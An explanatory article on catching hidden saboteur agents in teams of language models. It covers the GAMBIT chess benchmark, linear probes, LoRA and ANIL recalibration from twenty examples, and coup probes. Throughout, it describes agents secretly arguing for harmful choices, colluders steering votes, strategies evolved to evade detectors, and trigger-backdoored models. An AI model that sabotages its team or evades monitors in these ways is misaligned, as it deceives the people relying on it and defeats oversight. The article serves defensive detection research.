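# Detecting hidden saboteur agents in teams of language models with probes and few-shot recalibration

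## What a hidden saboteur is, and what a detector can look at

Saboteur detection in multi-agent systems is the task of finding a member that secretly works against the rest of a team of language models. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a role, written instructions and sometimes tools. In a team, several agents read one another's messages before settling on a joint answer. Such teams often beat a single model because one agent can correct another's mistake. But agents that accept corrections will also accept some bad advice, which a saboteur can exploit.

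Teams differ in how messages travel. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of team. In centralised teams, one coordinator hands out the work and collects the results. In layered teams, senior agents plan the work and junior agents carry it out. In decentralised teams, all agents read each other's messages and may vote. The researchers planted malicious agents in all three kinds of team and measured worse results in each.

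One defence is to ask the agents to watch each other. Another is to use a detector, a separate classifier that takes no part in the discussion and scores each agent on how likely it is to be the saboteur. The simplest detector has a few thousand parameters, compared with billions in the models it monitors.

### Saboteurs and honest mistakes

A saboteur is an agent that secretly works against its team's goal while appearing to serve it. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) call such an agent an "imposter" in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, and Xie and colleagues call it "intention-hiding". Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, study colluders, which usually work in groups but may act alone.

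Whoever deploys the team may write the hostile aim into an agent's role, or a document or tool may introduce it while the team is working. Someone may also have trained it into the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. In experiments, researchers usually supply the aim themselves through a private instruction, so they know for certain which agent is the saboteur.

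Giving wrong answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a saboteur. In one attack that Xie and colleagues tested, the malicious agent asks for more checks and more detail until the task takes far longer than it should. The final answer is about right, and the harm is the extra time. In another, the malicious agent keeps arguing for a defensible second-best option. An honest but overcautious agent does both. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore ran a control with a weak but honest model in a team of chess-playing agents. The team's median result fell about a third as much as it did with a saboteur.

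A single message may reveal little about whether its writer is a saboteur. In an invented example, four agents are planning to move a company's payroll to a new database, either by running the old and new databases side by side for a week or by switching over in one night. The first agent writes that a week of parallel running would expose rounding errors before anyone is paid. The second replies that rounding errors are a reasonable concern, but two live databases can fall out of sync, and nobody has said who would reconcile them. It recommends the one-night switch. Everything in the reply is true, and it could have come from either an honest agent that overrates that risk or a saboteur with orders to get the riskier plan adopted.

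A capable model that relies on its own judgement to identify saboteurs misses some and falsely accuses some honest agents. Le Mercier and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model their agents ran on, to read complete discussions and name the saboteurs. When it missed a saboteur, it reasoned that the agent was honest because it argued in good faith for a reasonable move, whereas a saboteur would push a bad one. The honest agents it accused were mostly ones that had changed their minds after reading the others, even though the discussion is meant to let agents do this.

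A detector can still use two kinds of evidence. Saboteurs may have habits of wording that are not apparent in any single message but that a classifier can learn from thousands of messages. The computation that produces a message may also differ between saboteurs and honest agents, even when the wording is the same.

### Hidden states, probes and heads

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state or activation. SmolLM3-3B, the open three-billion-parameter model that Le Mercier and colleagues use in their main detector, has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each. In this type of model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Many classifiers use the last token's hidden state because it is the only one that can draw on the whole text.

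A linear probe is a logistic regression on hidden states:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the bias. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as a probability. For example, if the hidden state had only two numbers, h = (2, −1), with weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·h + b would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p would be about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b to best predict the labels of known examples and does not change the language model. For SmolLM3-3B, the probe would have 2,049 adjustable numbers.

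Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to study what each layer of a network contributes, and found that their classes became easier to separate linearly with each layer. For a message of many tokens, the probe must produce one score. It can use the last token alone or average over the tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the averaged form, which computes w·x for the activation x at every token and then takes the mean.

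A probe that predicts well shows that the hidden states contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore treats probe accuracy as correlational evidence. A correlation is enough for an alarm as long as it lasts, but not when saboteurs change their behaviour or when the probe has learned something that merely accompanied sabotage in the training examples.

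A classification head does the same job as a linear probe, but it can divide the hidden states with a curved boundary instead of only a flat one. The head that Le Mercier and colleagues use has two layers, with about 2.1 million adjustable numbers in total. The first layer reduces the 2,048 numbers in a hidden state to 1,024 and passes each through a curved function (the hyperbolic tangent). The second turns the result into two scores, one for "saboteur" and one for "honest".

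The probe and the head both use the model's hidden states as they are. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes those states by training relatively few parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of a layer's weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction built from two thin matrices, A and B, so the layer computes Wx + s·B(Ax) instead of Wx. A reduces the input x to r numbers, B expands them back to full width, and s is a fixed scale. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million entries; with r = 16, the value in the chess study, A and B together have 65,536. Training adjusts A, B and the head at the same time, so that the model produces hidden states in which saboteurs and honest agents are further apart.

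### Whose hidden state the detector classifies

Reading detectors and agent-side probes both apply a small classifier to a hidden state h, and may use the same formula, p = sigmoid(w·h + b), but h comes from a different model in each. In a reading detector, a second language model reads the team's messages, and h is that model's hidden state. The suspect contributes only its text. In an agent-side probe, h is the hidden state of the suspected agent, recorded while that agent was writing.

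A reading detector needs only the agents' messages. Xie and colleagues assume a defender who knows the task and sees what the agents write but cannot see their instructions or internals. Customers of a commercial model are usually in the same position. Le Mercier and colleagues ran their agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's cloud service, which returns text but not hidden states, so they had to use a reading detector, with SmolLM3-3B reading the agents' messages. The same detector can be used on agents built on any model, but it may not work as well on them.

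A detector that reads agents' messages cannot find what no agent writes down. Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees in which some agents had a private instruction to push the group towards an unfair option. In 57% of these attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote, which left almost nothing for such a detector to use. This problem does not arise in the chess experiments, because the saboteur must always recommend its move in an open message.

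An agent-side probe needs white-box access, which means that somebody must run the suspect's model and record its activations. This is possible with open models and for a company that serves its own, but not when the agent comes from an outside supplier, and that may be the agent one worries about most. Each probe works on only one model, because another model's hidden states have different dimensions and meanings, so a mixed team needs several probes. Running a probe takes little extra compute, because the agent has already computed the activations to write its text. White-box access can improve detection. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes on the activations of coding agents were better at spotting malicious actions than monitors given only the actions.

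A less obvious weakness of agent-side probes is that they may detect that an agent was told to collude, whether or not it did. In the committee experiments of Mohsin and Rahman, the monitor receives each agent's public message and activations but never the secret instruction. Yet the agent computes its activations with that instruction in its context, so they carry traces of it. A probe may also miss sabotage that the model does not represent as sabotage. In some of the chess strategies, the model is not yet told that it is the saboteur when it writes its first message. It receives the ordinary instructions with a falsified verdict on a move, and justifies the verdict. A probe trained to find deceit might find little at that point, while a detector that reads the text would still have the misleading argument to examine.

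### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

A detector produces a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision: above it, the detector flags the agent. Suppose that a detector scores 400 cases, 100 of them saboteurs and 300 honest agents, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest | 20 | 280 | 300 |

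Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are saboteurs, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of saboteurs that the detector flags, 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the smaller of the two, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everyone or by flagging only one case it is certain of. All F1 values for GAMBIT, the chess benchmark, refer to the saboteur class, as in this calculation. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because a detector that never flags anyone would catch no saboteurs and still be right in 75% of cases, compared with 85% for the detector in the table.

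The base rate, or class prior, is the share of cases that are saboteurs, here 25%. Precision and F1 depend on it because each additional honest agent could trigger a false alarm. Recall does not change with the base rate at a fixed threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked saboteur gets a higher score than a randomly picked honest agent. A value of 0.5 means that the scores are no better than chance, and 1 means that every saboteur scores higher than every honest agent. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold or on the base rate. For the same reason, it does not show how many honest agents a given threshold would accuse. Mohsin and Rahman therefore also report a stricter measure, the recall when the threshold is set so that at most 1% of innocent episodes raise an alarm.

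### The GAMBIT testbed

Le Mercier and colleagues built and released GAMBIT, a benchmark for this problem. They had its teams play chess because a chess engine can score every decision without a human or language model as judge. The engine, Stockfish 16, plays against the team with its strength limited to about that of a national-level player. It also values positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The loss from a decision is the gap in centipawns between the best move on offer and the move the team chose.

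At each turn Stockfish puts forward four candidate moves, ranging from the best to a poor one, and the agents do not learn which is which. Four agents, normally all Gemini 3.1 Pro, then go through three phases:

1. Analysis. Each agent examines one of the candidates, grades it on a five-point scale and gives its reasons.
2. Discussion. Each agent reads all four analyses and writes a message recommending a move.
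3. Vote. Each agent names a first and a second choice. The move with the most first choices wins, and second choices break ties.

The agents keep no record of earlier turns. A game runs for 20 such decisions after a standard opening.

In games with a saboteur, one of the four agents takes that role, and in most experiments a random draw reassigns it each turn. The saboteur first analyses its move honestly in private. It then publishes an analysis that reverses the verdict and invents reasons, chooses a move that is weak but not the worst, recommends it in the discussion and votes for it. The authors avoided the worst move because arguing for an obvious blunder would give the saboteur away.

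How the saboteur argues depends on its strategy, a fixed combination of ten settings such as tone and type of chess argument. GAMBIT calls the settings genes and a combination a gene chain. It has 240 strategies in four generations, optimised over successive rounds to damage the team's play and evade detectors trained on earlier generations. A detector trained on the first two generations and tested on the last two therefore faces strategies that have, in effect, already adapted to detectors like it.

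The unit of data is the instance. It consists of the four first-phase analyses, the second-phase message of one agent and a label, saboteur or honest, for that agent. Votes are not part of it, and neither are earlier turns or the engine's valuations. Each turn yields four instances, one per agent, and at most one of them is positive. The dataset has three parts:

| Part | Strategies | Saboteur instances | Honest instances | Base rate |
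|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 178, from generations 1 and 2 | 3,650 | 18,454 | 16.5% |
| Test | 62, from generations 3 and 4 | 1,382 | 4,318 | 24.2% |
| Deployment | 20 of the 62 test strategies, replayed in live games | 1,591 | 7,957 | 16.7% |
| All | 240 | 6,623 | 30,729 | 17.7% |

The training part also contains 399 saboteur instances from strategies that predate the system of ten settings. The training and test parts share no strategies. No detector is trained on the deployment part.

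The 37,352 labelled deliberations reported in the paper are instances, and each turn supplies four, so there are only 9,338 separate discussions. The four instances of a turn contain the same four analyses and differ only in the second-phase message and the agent in question. They are therefore far from independent, and the dataset contains less distinct evidence than 37,352 independent instances would.

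The labels in GAMBIT mark which agent had the saboteur's role, whether or not it did damage. The paper examines 634 turns in which a saboteur had won over all three honest agents. In 548 of them, the move it pushed worsened the team's position by less than 30 centipawns, which the scoring counts as harmless. A detector therefore cannot succeed by noticing that the team has just played badly, and a correct flag often identifies an agent that did little harm on that turn.

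Because the experimenters assign the role, the labels are exact, which would be very hard to achieve with real incidents. The data are more limited in other respects. Only one expert in chess and language models, a co-author of the paper, checked the quality of the discussions. Nearly all the text comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because only two of the eight model configurations tested played acceptable chess and it was clearly the stronger. Every team has four members and at most one saboteur at a time.

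## Recalibrating a detector from twenty labelled examples

Detectors do worse on sabotage strategies that appeared after their training. On GAMBIT's generations 3 and 4, the best detectors reach an F1 of only about 0.61. Retraining with the new strategies included would take hours and many more labelled messages, and the saboteurs might change again before it finished. Recalibration is quicker because it needs only a few labelled messages of the new kind and a small update to the detector. Le Mercier and colleagues use 20 labelled instances of one strategy, 10 from saboteurs and 10 from honest agents, and adjust only the classification head.

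Twenty examples are very few for a head with 2.1 million parameters. Many settings of those parameters would classify all 20 correctly and still fail on the next message. Meta-learning deals with this by repeating the same small update hundreds of times on old strategies during training, and changing the detector's starting weights until the update works well.

### From MAML to ANIL

A widely used method of this kind is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It treats whole tasks as training examples. A task might be to tell five kinds of object apart from a few pictures of each. Every task has a support set of labelled examples to learn from and a query set of further examples for scoring the result. Training runs two loops:

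Inner loop: θ′ = θ − α × ∇L_support(θ)

Outer loop: θ ← θ − β × ∇ΣL_query(θ′)

θ is the model's weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, α and β are step sizes, and Σ sums the losses over several tasks. The inner loop starts from the same θ for every task and takes a small step that improves the predictions on that task's support set. The outer loop changes θ so that the weights after the inner step predict well on the query sets.

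Ordinary training reduces the loss at the weights θ, whereas MAML reduces the loss at θ′, the weights after the inner step. Two models that are equally accurate before that step can differ greatly in accuracy after it. Finn and colleagues describe MAML as making the loss on new tasks highly sensitive to the weights, so that a small change in the right direction reduces the loss a lot.

MAML takes a lot of computation because θ′ depends on θ through a gradient. By the chain rule, the outer gradient for one task is (I − αH) × ∇L_query(θ′), where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss. For a model with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. Software can multiply H by a vector without writing H out, but this takes an extra backward pass through the network.

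In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested whether MAML succeeds because the inner loop quickly reshapes the whole network for each task, or because the starting weights already produce features that suit many tasks. They took a MAML-trained image classifier with four convolutional layers and a final head, and let the inner loop change only the head. With five labelled pictures per class, accuracy fell only from 63.1% to 61.0%. They also compared each layer's output before and after an unrestricted inner loop, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The four convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5, so nearly all the change was in the head.

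This led to ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), in which the inner loop adjusts only the head, both in training and in use. ANIL reached 61.5% on the same image task and did slightly better than MAML on a set of handwritten characters. A training step ran 1.7 times faster on average, and adaptation to a new task was 4.1 times faster.

Unlike the classifiers in these image tasks, a saboteur detector has the same two classes in every task, and its head only needs to weigh the existing features differently for a new strategy. An image classifier's head has to change because its first output may stand for "dog" in one task and "aeroplane" in the next. If the hidden states of saboteurs and honest agents overlap completely, no change to the detector's head will separate them.

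Head-only adaptation may also be a poor choice when new tasks are very unlike the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, a later method that does the reverse of ANIL by updating the body of the network in the inner loop and keeping the output layer fixed. BOIL outperformed both MAML and ANIL on tasks from a different domain. GAMBIT does not test this case, because its new strategies come from the same chess-playing teams as the old ones.

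### The two loops in the chess detector

In GAMBIT, a task is one sabotage strategy. Each training step in Le Mercier and colleagues' version of ANIL has three parts:

1. The program draws four strategies. For each it picks a support set of 10 saboteur and 10 honest instances, and a query set of 10 saboteur and 50 honest instances from other turns.
2. For each strategy, the inner loop takes one step on the head: head′ = head − 0.01 × gradient of the support loss.
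3. The outer loop computes the query loss with head′ in place of the head. Its gradient then updates the LoRA weights and the original head, with step sizes of 0.0002 and 0.001.

After training, recalibration runs only the inner loop. The program takes only seconds to compute hidden states for the 20 labelled instances and update the head with one step.

Leaving the backbone (the language model with its LoRA matrices) out of the inner loop makes this feasible at three billion parameters. MAML would need a separate updated copy of the backbone's trainable weights for each of the four strategies, and the outer gradient would have to pass back through each update. With ANIL, only the head differs between strategies. The program runs the support instances through the language model once, keeps the 20 last-token hidden states and discards everything a backward pass would need. The inner step is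 then a small calculation on those 20 vectors. Only the query instances require a backward pass through the language model.

The support hidden states depend on the LoRA weights, so head′ does too. Computing the exact outer gradient would require backpropagating through that dependence into the language model. The researchers avoid this remaining second-order computation with first-order ANIL, an approximation that ignores the dependence and applies the head gradient computed at head′ directly to the original head.

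The method worked on only one of the two language models the researchers tried. With the other, the smaller LFM 1.2B, the training loss fell from 0.90 to 0.001 within 125 steps, but the detector never flagged a saboteur in validation. The researchers suggest that the model is too small for meta-learning. However, ANIL computes its training loss after the inner step, whereas the validation used the head before any such step, so the detector may have come to rely on recalibration. The researchers left this detector out of the recalibration test, so its F1 after 20 examples is unknown.

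### One step by hand

The effect of the inner step is easiest to see in a linear probe with a single feature. Suppose the support set contains one saboteur with h = 2 and one honest agent with h = 0. The probe starts with w = 0 and b = −1.10, so it gives both agents a probability of sigmoid(−1.10) ≈ 0.25 of being a saboteur.

With the usual loss for logistic regression, the gradient for w is the average of (p − y)h and the gradient for b is the average of (p − y), where y is 1 for a saboteur and 0 for an honest agent. With a step size of 1:

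- The gradient for w is [(0.25 − 1) × 2 + (0.25 − 0) × 0] / 2 = −0.75, so w rises from 0 to 0.75.
- The gradient for b is [(0.25 − 1) + (0.25 − 0)] / 2 = −0.25, so b rises from −1.10 to −0.85.

The saboteur's probability is sigmoid(0.75 × 2 − 0.85) = sigmoid(0.65) ≈ 0.66, and the honest agent's is sigmoid(−0.85) ≈ 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe now catches the saboteur it missed before.

The honest agent's score has also gone up, although nothing about the agent is suspicious. Half of the support set are saboteurs, well above the probe's starting probability of 0.25, so the step raises the bias for every agent. This shift produces extra false alarms where saboteurs are rare.

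If h had been 1 for both agents, the same step would have moved both to 0.35. The head can only use differences already present in the hidden states, and the outer loop trains the LoRA weights to produce these differences.

The real step size is 0.01, with which the toy saboteur would move only from 0.250 to 0.253. For a linear probe, one step changes the input to the sigmoid for an instance with hidden state h by

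(α / n) × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(hᵢ·h + 1),

where the sum runs over the n support examples. With 2,048 entries in each hidden state, the product hᵢ·h can be very large, and then a step of 0.01 may be enough. The formula is only a guide to the two-layer head, but it shows that a suitable step size depends on the scale of the hidden states. ANIL trains the backbone and the head with this exact step size.

Le Mercier and colleagues describe the inner loss as unweighted in one appendix, but in another they give errors on saboteurs three times the weight of other errors, so it is unclear which version they used. In the toy example, a weight of 3 (with the loss divided by the total weight) would give the saboteur a score of 0.84 and the honest agent a score of 0.35.

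### Gains on 62 new strategies

To test the detectors, the researchers recalibrated each one separately to each of the 62 strategies in generations 3 and 4, restoring its original weights before each recalibration. They repeated this with five random draws of the support set. The query sets had one saboteur instance for every five honest ones, the same ratio as in ANIL's training.

The comparison included ANIL, ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the same language model with the same LoRA settings and head design, and two logistic regressions. One regression used sentence embeddings (vectors from a small, fixed text encoder), and the other used the frequencies of word pairs. Each method received one step of size 0.01.

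| Detector | F1 before | F1 after | Mean change | Strategies improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, ANIL | 0.547 | 0.740 | +0.193 | 43 of 62 |
| SmolLM3-3B, SFT | 0.537 | 0.562 | +0.025 | 20 of 62 |
| LFM 1.2B, SFT | 0.413 | 0.412 | 0.000 | 2 of 62 |
| Embeddings, all five messages | | | +0.001 | 1 of 62 |
| Embeddings, discussion message only | | | 0.000 | 1 of 62 |
| Word pairs | | | 0.000 | 1 of 62 |

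ANIL and SFT started with almost the same score, but ANIL gained about eight times as much. ANIL's gains varied widely across strategies. On the 13 strategies where it started below 0.1, it gained about 0.41 on average, but only four of them ended above 0.5. Another 19 strategies did not improve, with 15 staying the same and four losing up to 0.019. All 19 had started at 0.957 or higher, so they had almost no room to improve.

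Here are six strategies from the full results, averaged over the five draws:

| Strategy | SFT before → after | ANIL before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn structure, aggressive tone, vague (gen. 4) | 0.000 → 0.155 | 0.000 → 0.722 |
| Tactics, aggressive tone, short variation (gen. 4) | 0.000 → 0.124 | 0.073 → 0.741 |
| Piece activity, neutral tone, reluctant opening (gen. 4) | 0.073 → 0.070 | 0.036 → 0.079 |
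| Practical risk, aggressive tone, long variation (gen. 3) | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| Practical risk, neutral tone, vague (gen. 4) | 0.822 → 0.822 | 0.681 → 0.809 |
| Tactics, aggressive tone, vague (gen. 3) | 0.820 → 0.820 | 0.268 → 0.741 |

In the last two rows, ANIL starts well below SFT. Recalibration closes most of the gap, but ANIL still ends below the SFT detector, which had no useful recalibration. ANIL's gain of +0.473 in the last row is one of its largest, but it makes up for a weakness that SFT did not have.

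Recalibration helps most where the original detector has largely failed. Detection improved for all 40 strategies of generation 4, with a mean gain of about 0.28, while the mean gain for the 22 strategies of generation 3 was about 0.04. The overall average of 0.193 therefore depends on how many strategies of each generation the test contains.

A single setting also accounts for much of the gain. In 21 of the 62 strategies, the saboteur's discussion message states its recommendation directly, without first praising or conceding another agent's point. ANIL started at 0.33 or lower on all of these, and they account for about two thirds of the total improvement. The 62 results are therefore far from independent, and much of what the detector learns may be how to recognise one form of message. Twenty examples of one such strategy might have been enough for the other 20 strategies as well, but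 the test doesn't measure this because it restores the original weights every time.

The individual scores are also imprecise. The 62 strategies have 1,382 saboteur instances, or about 22 each. After 10 go into the support set, about 12 remain for scoring, so catching one more raises recall by about 0.08. The five draws reshuffle the same few instances, so they add less information than five fresh samples would. An average over 62 strategies is much less noisy than any one row, and the gap between +0.193 and +0.025 is too large for a few lucky draws to explain.

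### Why the number of improved strategies misleads

Le Mercier and colleagues tried larger step sizes of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 3 and 10 on the word-pair detector, but none improved F1 on average. With a step size of 10 and query sets in which saboteurs were much rarer, the detector improved on 33 of the 62 strategies. By that count, it looks like a modest success, and better than SFT's 20 in the main test.

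The large step improved F1 in 33 of the 62 cases, by an average of 0.008, and lowered it in the other 29, by an average of 0.408. The mean change was therefore (33 × 0.008 − 29 × 0.408) / 62 ≈ −0.187. The researchers use the mean change in F1 as their main result because counting improvements alone would hide the size of the losses.

Counting improvements has the opposite fault for ANIL. ANIL's 43 improvements include one of 0.011 and one of 0.722, which count equally. On most of the 19 strategies where ANIL did not improve, it already made almost no mistakes.

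### The cost of training

ANIL reached its best checkpoint (the saved version with the highest validation score) after 53 minutes on a GPU with 141 GB of memory. SFT took 17 hours and 33 minutes on a GPU with 45 GB. The first version of the paper used these times to claim that ANIL was 20 times faster, but training time depends on the hardware as well as the method.

The current version also counts backbone passes, meaning how often a training instance goes through the language model with a gradient. This count does not depend on the GPU:

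| | SFT | ANIL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to the best checkpoint | 45,792 | 12,000 | 3.8 |
| Passes in the whole run | 114,480 | 42,000 | 2.7 |

Each ANIL step takes 240 such passes, one for each of 60 query instances in four strategies, and the best checkpoint came at step 50. The count omits the 80 support instances per step, which take less compute because they go through the model without a gradient. Even if each counted as a full pass, the ratio to the best checkpoint would still be about 2.9.

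The figure of 3.8 also depends on how often each run evaluated its checkpoints. The ANIL run evaluated them every 25 steps, or 6,000 passes, and the SFT run once per epoch, or 22,896 passes. SFT could not have recorded a best checkpoint before the end of its first epoch, even if it had reached its top score earlier. The two runs probably also used different kinds of data to select checkpoints. SFT scored 0.612 in both validation and the test, while ANIL scored 0.985 in validation, on held-out strategies from the older generations, and 0.616 in the test. ANIL does appear to need less compute to train, perhaps a third as much, but these differences make the exact ratio unreliable.

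Recalibrating either detector takes little time. All 310 recalibrations, five draws for each of 62 strategies, took under 14 minutes per detector, and most of that time was spent computing hidden states.

### Whether SFT had a fair chance

Throughout training, ANIL optimizes the detector for the update that the test applies. In both training and the test, the support set has the same size and balance, the step has the same size, and the query sets have the same ratio of saboteurs to honest agents. The program also turns on dropout, which randomly disables part of the head, during the step in both. The SFT detector first goes through this procedure in the test.

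Le Mercier and colleagues run SFT for a single step of size 0.01. They report no results for several steps, other step sizes, or a head fitted fully to the 20 examples. Any of these would be easy to use in practice, since the hidden states are already available and the head trains in seconds.

The SFT results suggest that the step was too small for that detector. Its average F1 did not change on 36 of the 62 strategies, although on 16 of these it had started below 0.9 and had room to improve. For one strategy, F1 was 0.580 both before and after the step, across five different support sets. The step apparently moved few or no instances across the threshold, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence about whether SFT's hidden states contain enough information to catch the saboteur.

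The lack of any gain for the embedding detectors follows almost directly from the step size. The encoder scales every embedding to length 1, so hᵢ·h in the formula above cannot exceed 1. If the loss is an average over the 20 examples, as is usual, a step of 0.01 can change the input to the sigmoid by at most 0.02 for a single embedding, and the probability by at most 0.005. Only an instance already almost at the threshold could be classified differently. The researchers tried larger steps on the word-pair detector but not on the embedding detectors.

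There are reasons to expect meta-training to help. Raghu and colleagues found that features from ordinary training on many image tasks at once did worse on new tasks than features from an untrained network, whereas features from MAML and ANIL did well. The chess result also shows that ANIL's head responds to one small step, while SFT's hardly does. It is still unknown how much of the eightfold gap would remain after a proper search over step sizes and numbers of steps for SFT.

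### Examples in a prompt

Labelled examples can also go into a language model's prompt, with no change to its weights. Le Mercier and colleagues tried this with the untrained SmolLM3-3B, on 20 of the new strategies and one draw of the support set. Given the 20 labelled instances, the model reached an F1 of 0.151, and its flags were no more accurate than chance. The ANIL detector reached 0.704 after one adaptation step on the same instances.

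A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better. The researchers gave it a fixed set of ten labelled examples from the training part and asked it about one saboteur and three honest agents for each of the 240 strategies. It caught 239 of the 240 saboteurs and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the honest agents. ANIL without recalibration missed 32 saboteurs but flagged no honest agents, so its F1 was slightly higher, at 0.929 against 0.910.

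That comparison favours ANIL, because it had trained on 178 of the 240 strategies. On the 62 new strategies, Gemini must have caught at least 61 saboteurs. If its false-alarm rate was the same on those, its F1 with one saboteur for every five honest agents would be about 0.85, compared with 0.740 for ANIL after recalibration. This is only an estimate from two separate tests, and false alarms would lower Gemini's F1 more where saboteurs are rarer. Gemini also costs nearly three cents per query with ten examples, while the small detector runs locally. However, Gemini needed no examples of the new strategy.

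### A few real examples for "coup probes"

Experiments with "coup probes" looked at a similar problem without meta-learning. A coup probe is an agent-side probe meant to raise an alarm when the model plots to escape or take over. Real examples would be very scarce, so developers would train the probe mainly on staged ones. If they caught the first real attempts, they could add them to the training data.

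A small informal experiment imitated this with two Qwen2.5 models, which were instructed to misbehave whenever a question contained a certain string. The 7-billion-parameter model had to add a hostile phrase to its answer, and the 14-billion-parameter model had to answer wrongly. For the staged examples, the experimenter fed the model a hostile phrase or a wrong answer without the trigger and recorded the activations. The probe was trained on several hundred examples, half of them harmless. The experimenter then replaced up to 30 of the staged examples with cases in which the model had itself responded to the trigger, retrained the probe and averaged AUROC over 100 random splits.

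A few real examples modestly improved the probe wherever it was not already perfect. The size of the improvement varied greatly with the layer and with the tokens that the probe averaged over. Some probes that averaged over all the tokens of the answer were perfect without any real examples. This is unsurprising for the hostile phrase, because the probe only had to recognise a fixed string.

When probes used only the first five tokens, adding staged examples often made them less accurate. In one comparison, a probe trained on five real and five harmless examples did better than one trained on five real, 308 staged and 313 harmless examples. The second probe had learned a difference that did not hold for the real cases.

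Coup probes are not reading detectors, and the misbehaviour was much simpler than an argument about chess, so the results may not carry over to GAMBIT. The results do show that a complete refit on ten examples can sometimes beat a detector that keeps its old training data. The equivalent test in GAMBIT would be to fit a new head from scratch on the 20 support examples alone, once with the SFT hidden states and once with the ANIL hidden states. If the new heads did equally well, ANIL's advantage would lie mostly in how its own head responds to a single adaptation step. If the new head did better on the ANIL hidden states, meta-training would have produced more useful features.

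## How class imbalance changes what a detector reports

Recalibration raised the ANIL detector's F1 by 0.193 on query sets with one saboteur for every five honest instances. When Le Mercier and colleagues repeated the test with one saboteur for every 75, recalibration lowered F1 by 0.134. Both tests used the same checkpoint, 20 labelled examples and gradient step, and differed only in the class prior, or base rate.

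GAMBIT involves several class priors:

| Where it applies | Saboteur : honest | Share of saboteurs | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support set | 1:1 | 50% | 0 |
| A single turn under attack | 1:3 | 25% | −1.10 |
| Test part | 1:3.1 | 24.2% | −1.14 |
| ANIL's query sets, in training and in the standard test | 1:5 | 16.7% | −1.61 |
| Training part | 1:5.1 | 16.5% | −1.62 |
| Broad query set | 1:75 | 1.3% | −4.32 |

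The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio in the second column. In a team of four, a ratio of 1:75 means that a saboteur is at work on one turn in 19. The researchers describe this ratio as the prior for a full game log rather than for a turn under attack. Real saboteurs would presumably be even rarer.

### Detectors that never flag anyone

Class imbalance can ruin a detector during training. Four of Le Mercier and colleagues' ten training runs produced a detector that output "honest" every time. Two were SFT runs of R1-Qwen 8B, a reasoning model, and the other two were the ANIL runs of LFM 1.2B. In each pair, one run used the standard split, which trains on generations 1 and 2, and the other used a split that mixes all four generations.

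Validation accuracy stayed at 0.758 on the standard split and 0.750 on the mixed split from the first checkpoint to the last. These figures equal the shares of honest instances in the validation data. Recall and F1 for saboteurs were 0 throughout.

A detector can lower its loss without using the messages. If it starts by giving every agent a 0.5 probability of being a saboteur, its average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Lowering the bias until every agent gets 0.165, the share of saboteurs in the training data, cuts the loss to about 0.448. Every score is then below the threshold of 0.5, so the detector flags nobody.

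To improve further, it has to find a difference between the classes. For a linear probe that gives everyone the probability π, the share of saboteurs, the gradient for the bias is zero and the gradient for the weights is

π(1 − π) × (mean hidden state of honest agents − mean hidden state of saboteurs).

If the two means nearly coincide, this gradient is tiny and training stalls. A linear probe on fixed hidden states can still reach the best solution, because its loss has no other local minimum. LoRA training with a two-layer head has no such guarantee. Le Mercier and colleagues describe the collapsed runs as stuck in a local minimum that the LoRA weights could not leave within the training budget.

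To prevent collapse, the researchers set the head's learning rate to 0.001, five times the 0.0002 used for the LoRA weights. They say this ratio prevents collapse, so they left the SFT loss unweighted. The evidence for this is thin, because R1-Qwen 8B collapsed with the same two rates and the researchers report no comparison with equal rates. A more common remedy is to give errors on saboteurs more weight in the loss. One appendix lists a weight of 3 for the ANIL runs, but LFM 1.2B still collapsed.

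The researchers suggest that LoRA, which trains only 0.25% of R1-Qwen 8B's parameters, may train too few to turn a model trained heavily on chains of reasoning into a two-class classifier. They suggest that LFM 1.2B failed because it is small. They also conclude that a model's pre-training matters more than its size for this task, but a comparison of three models that differ in size, architecture and training data cannot establish this.

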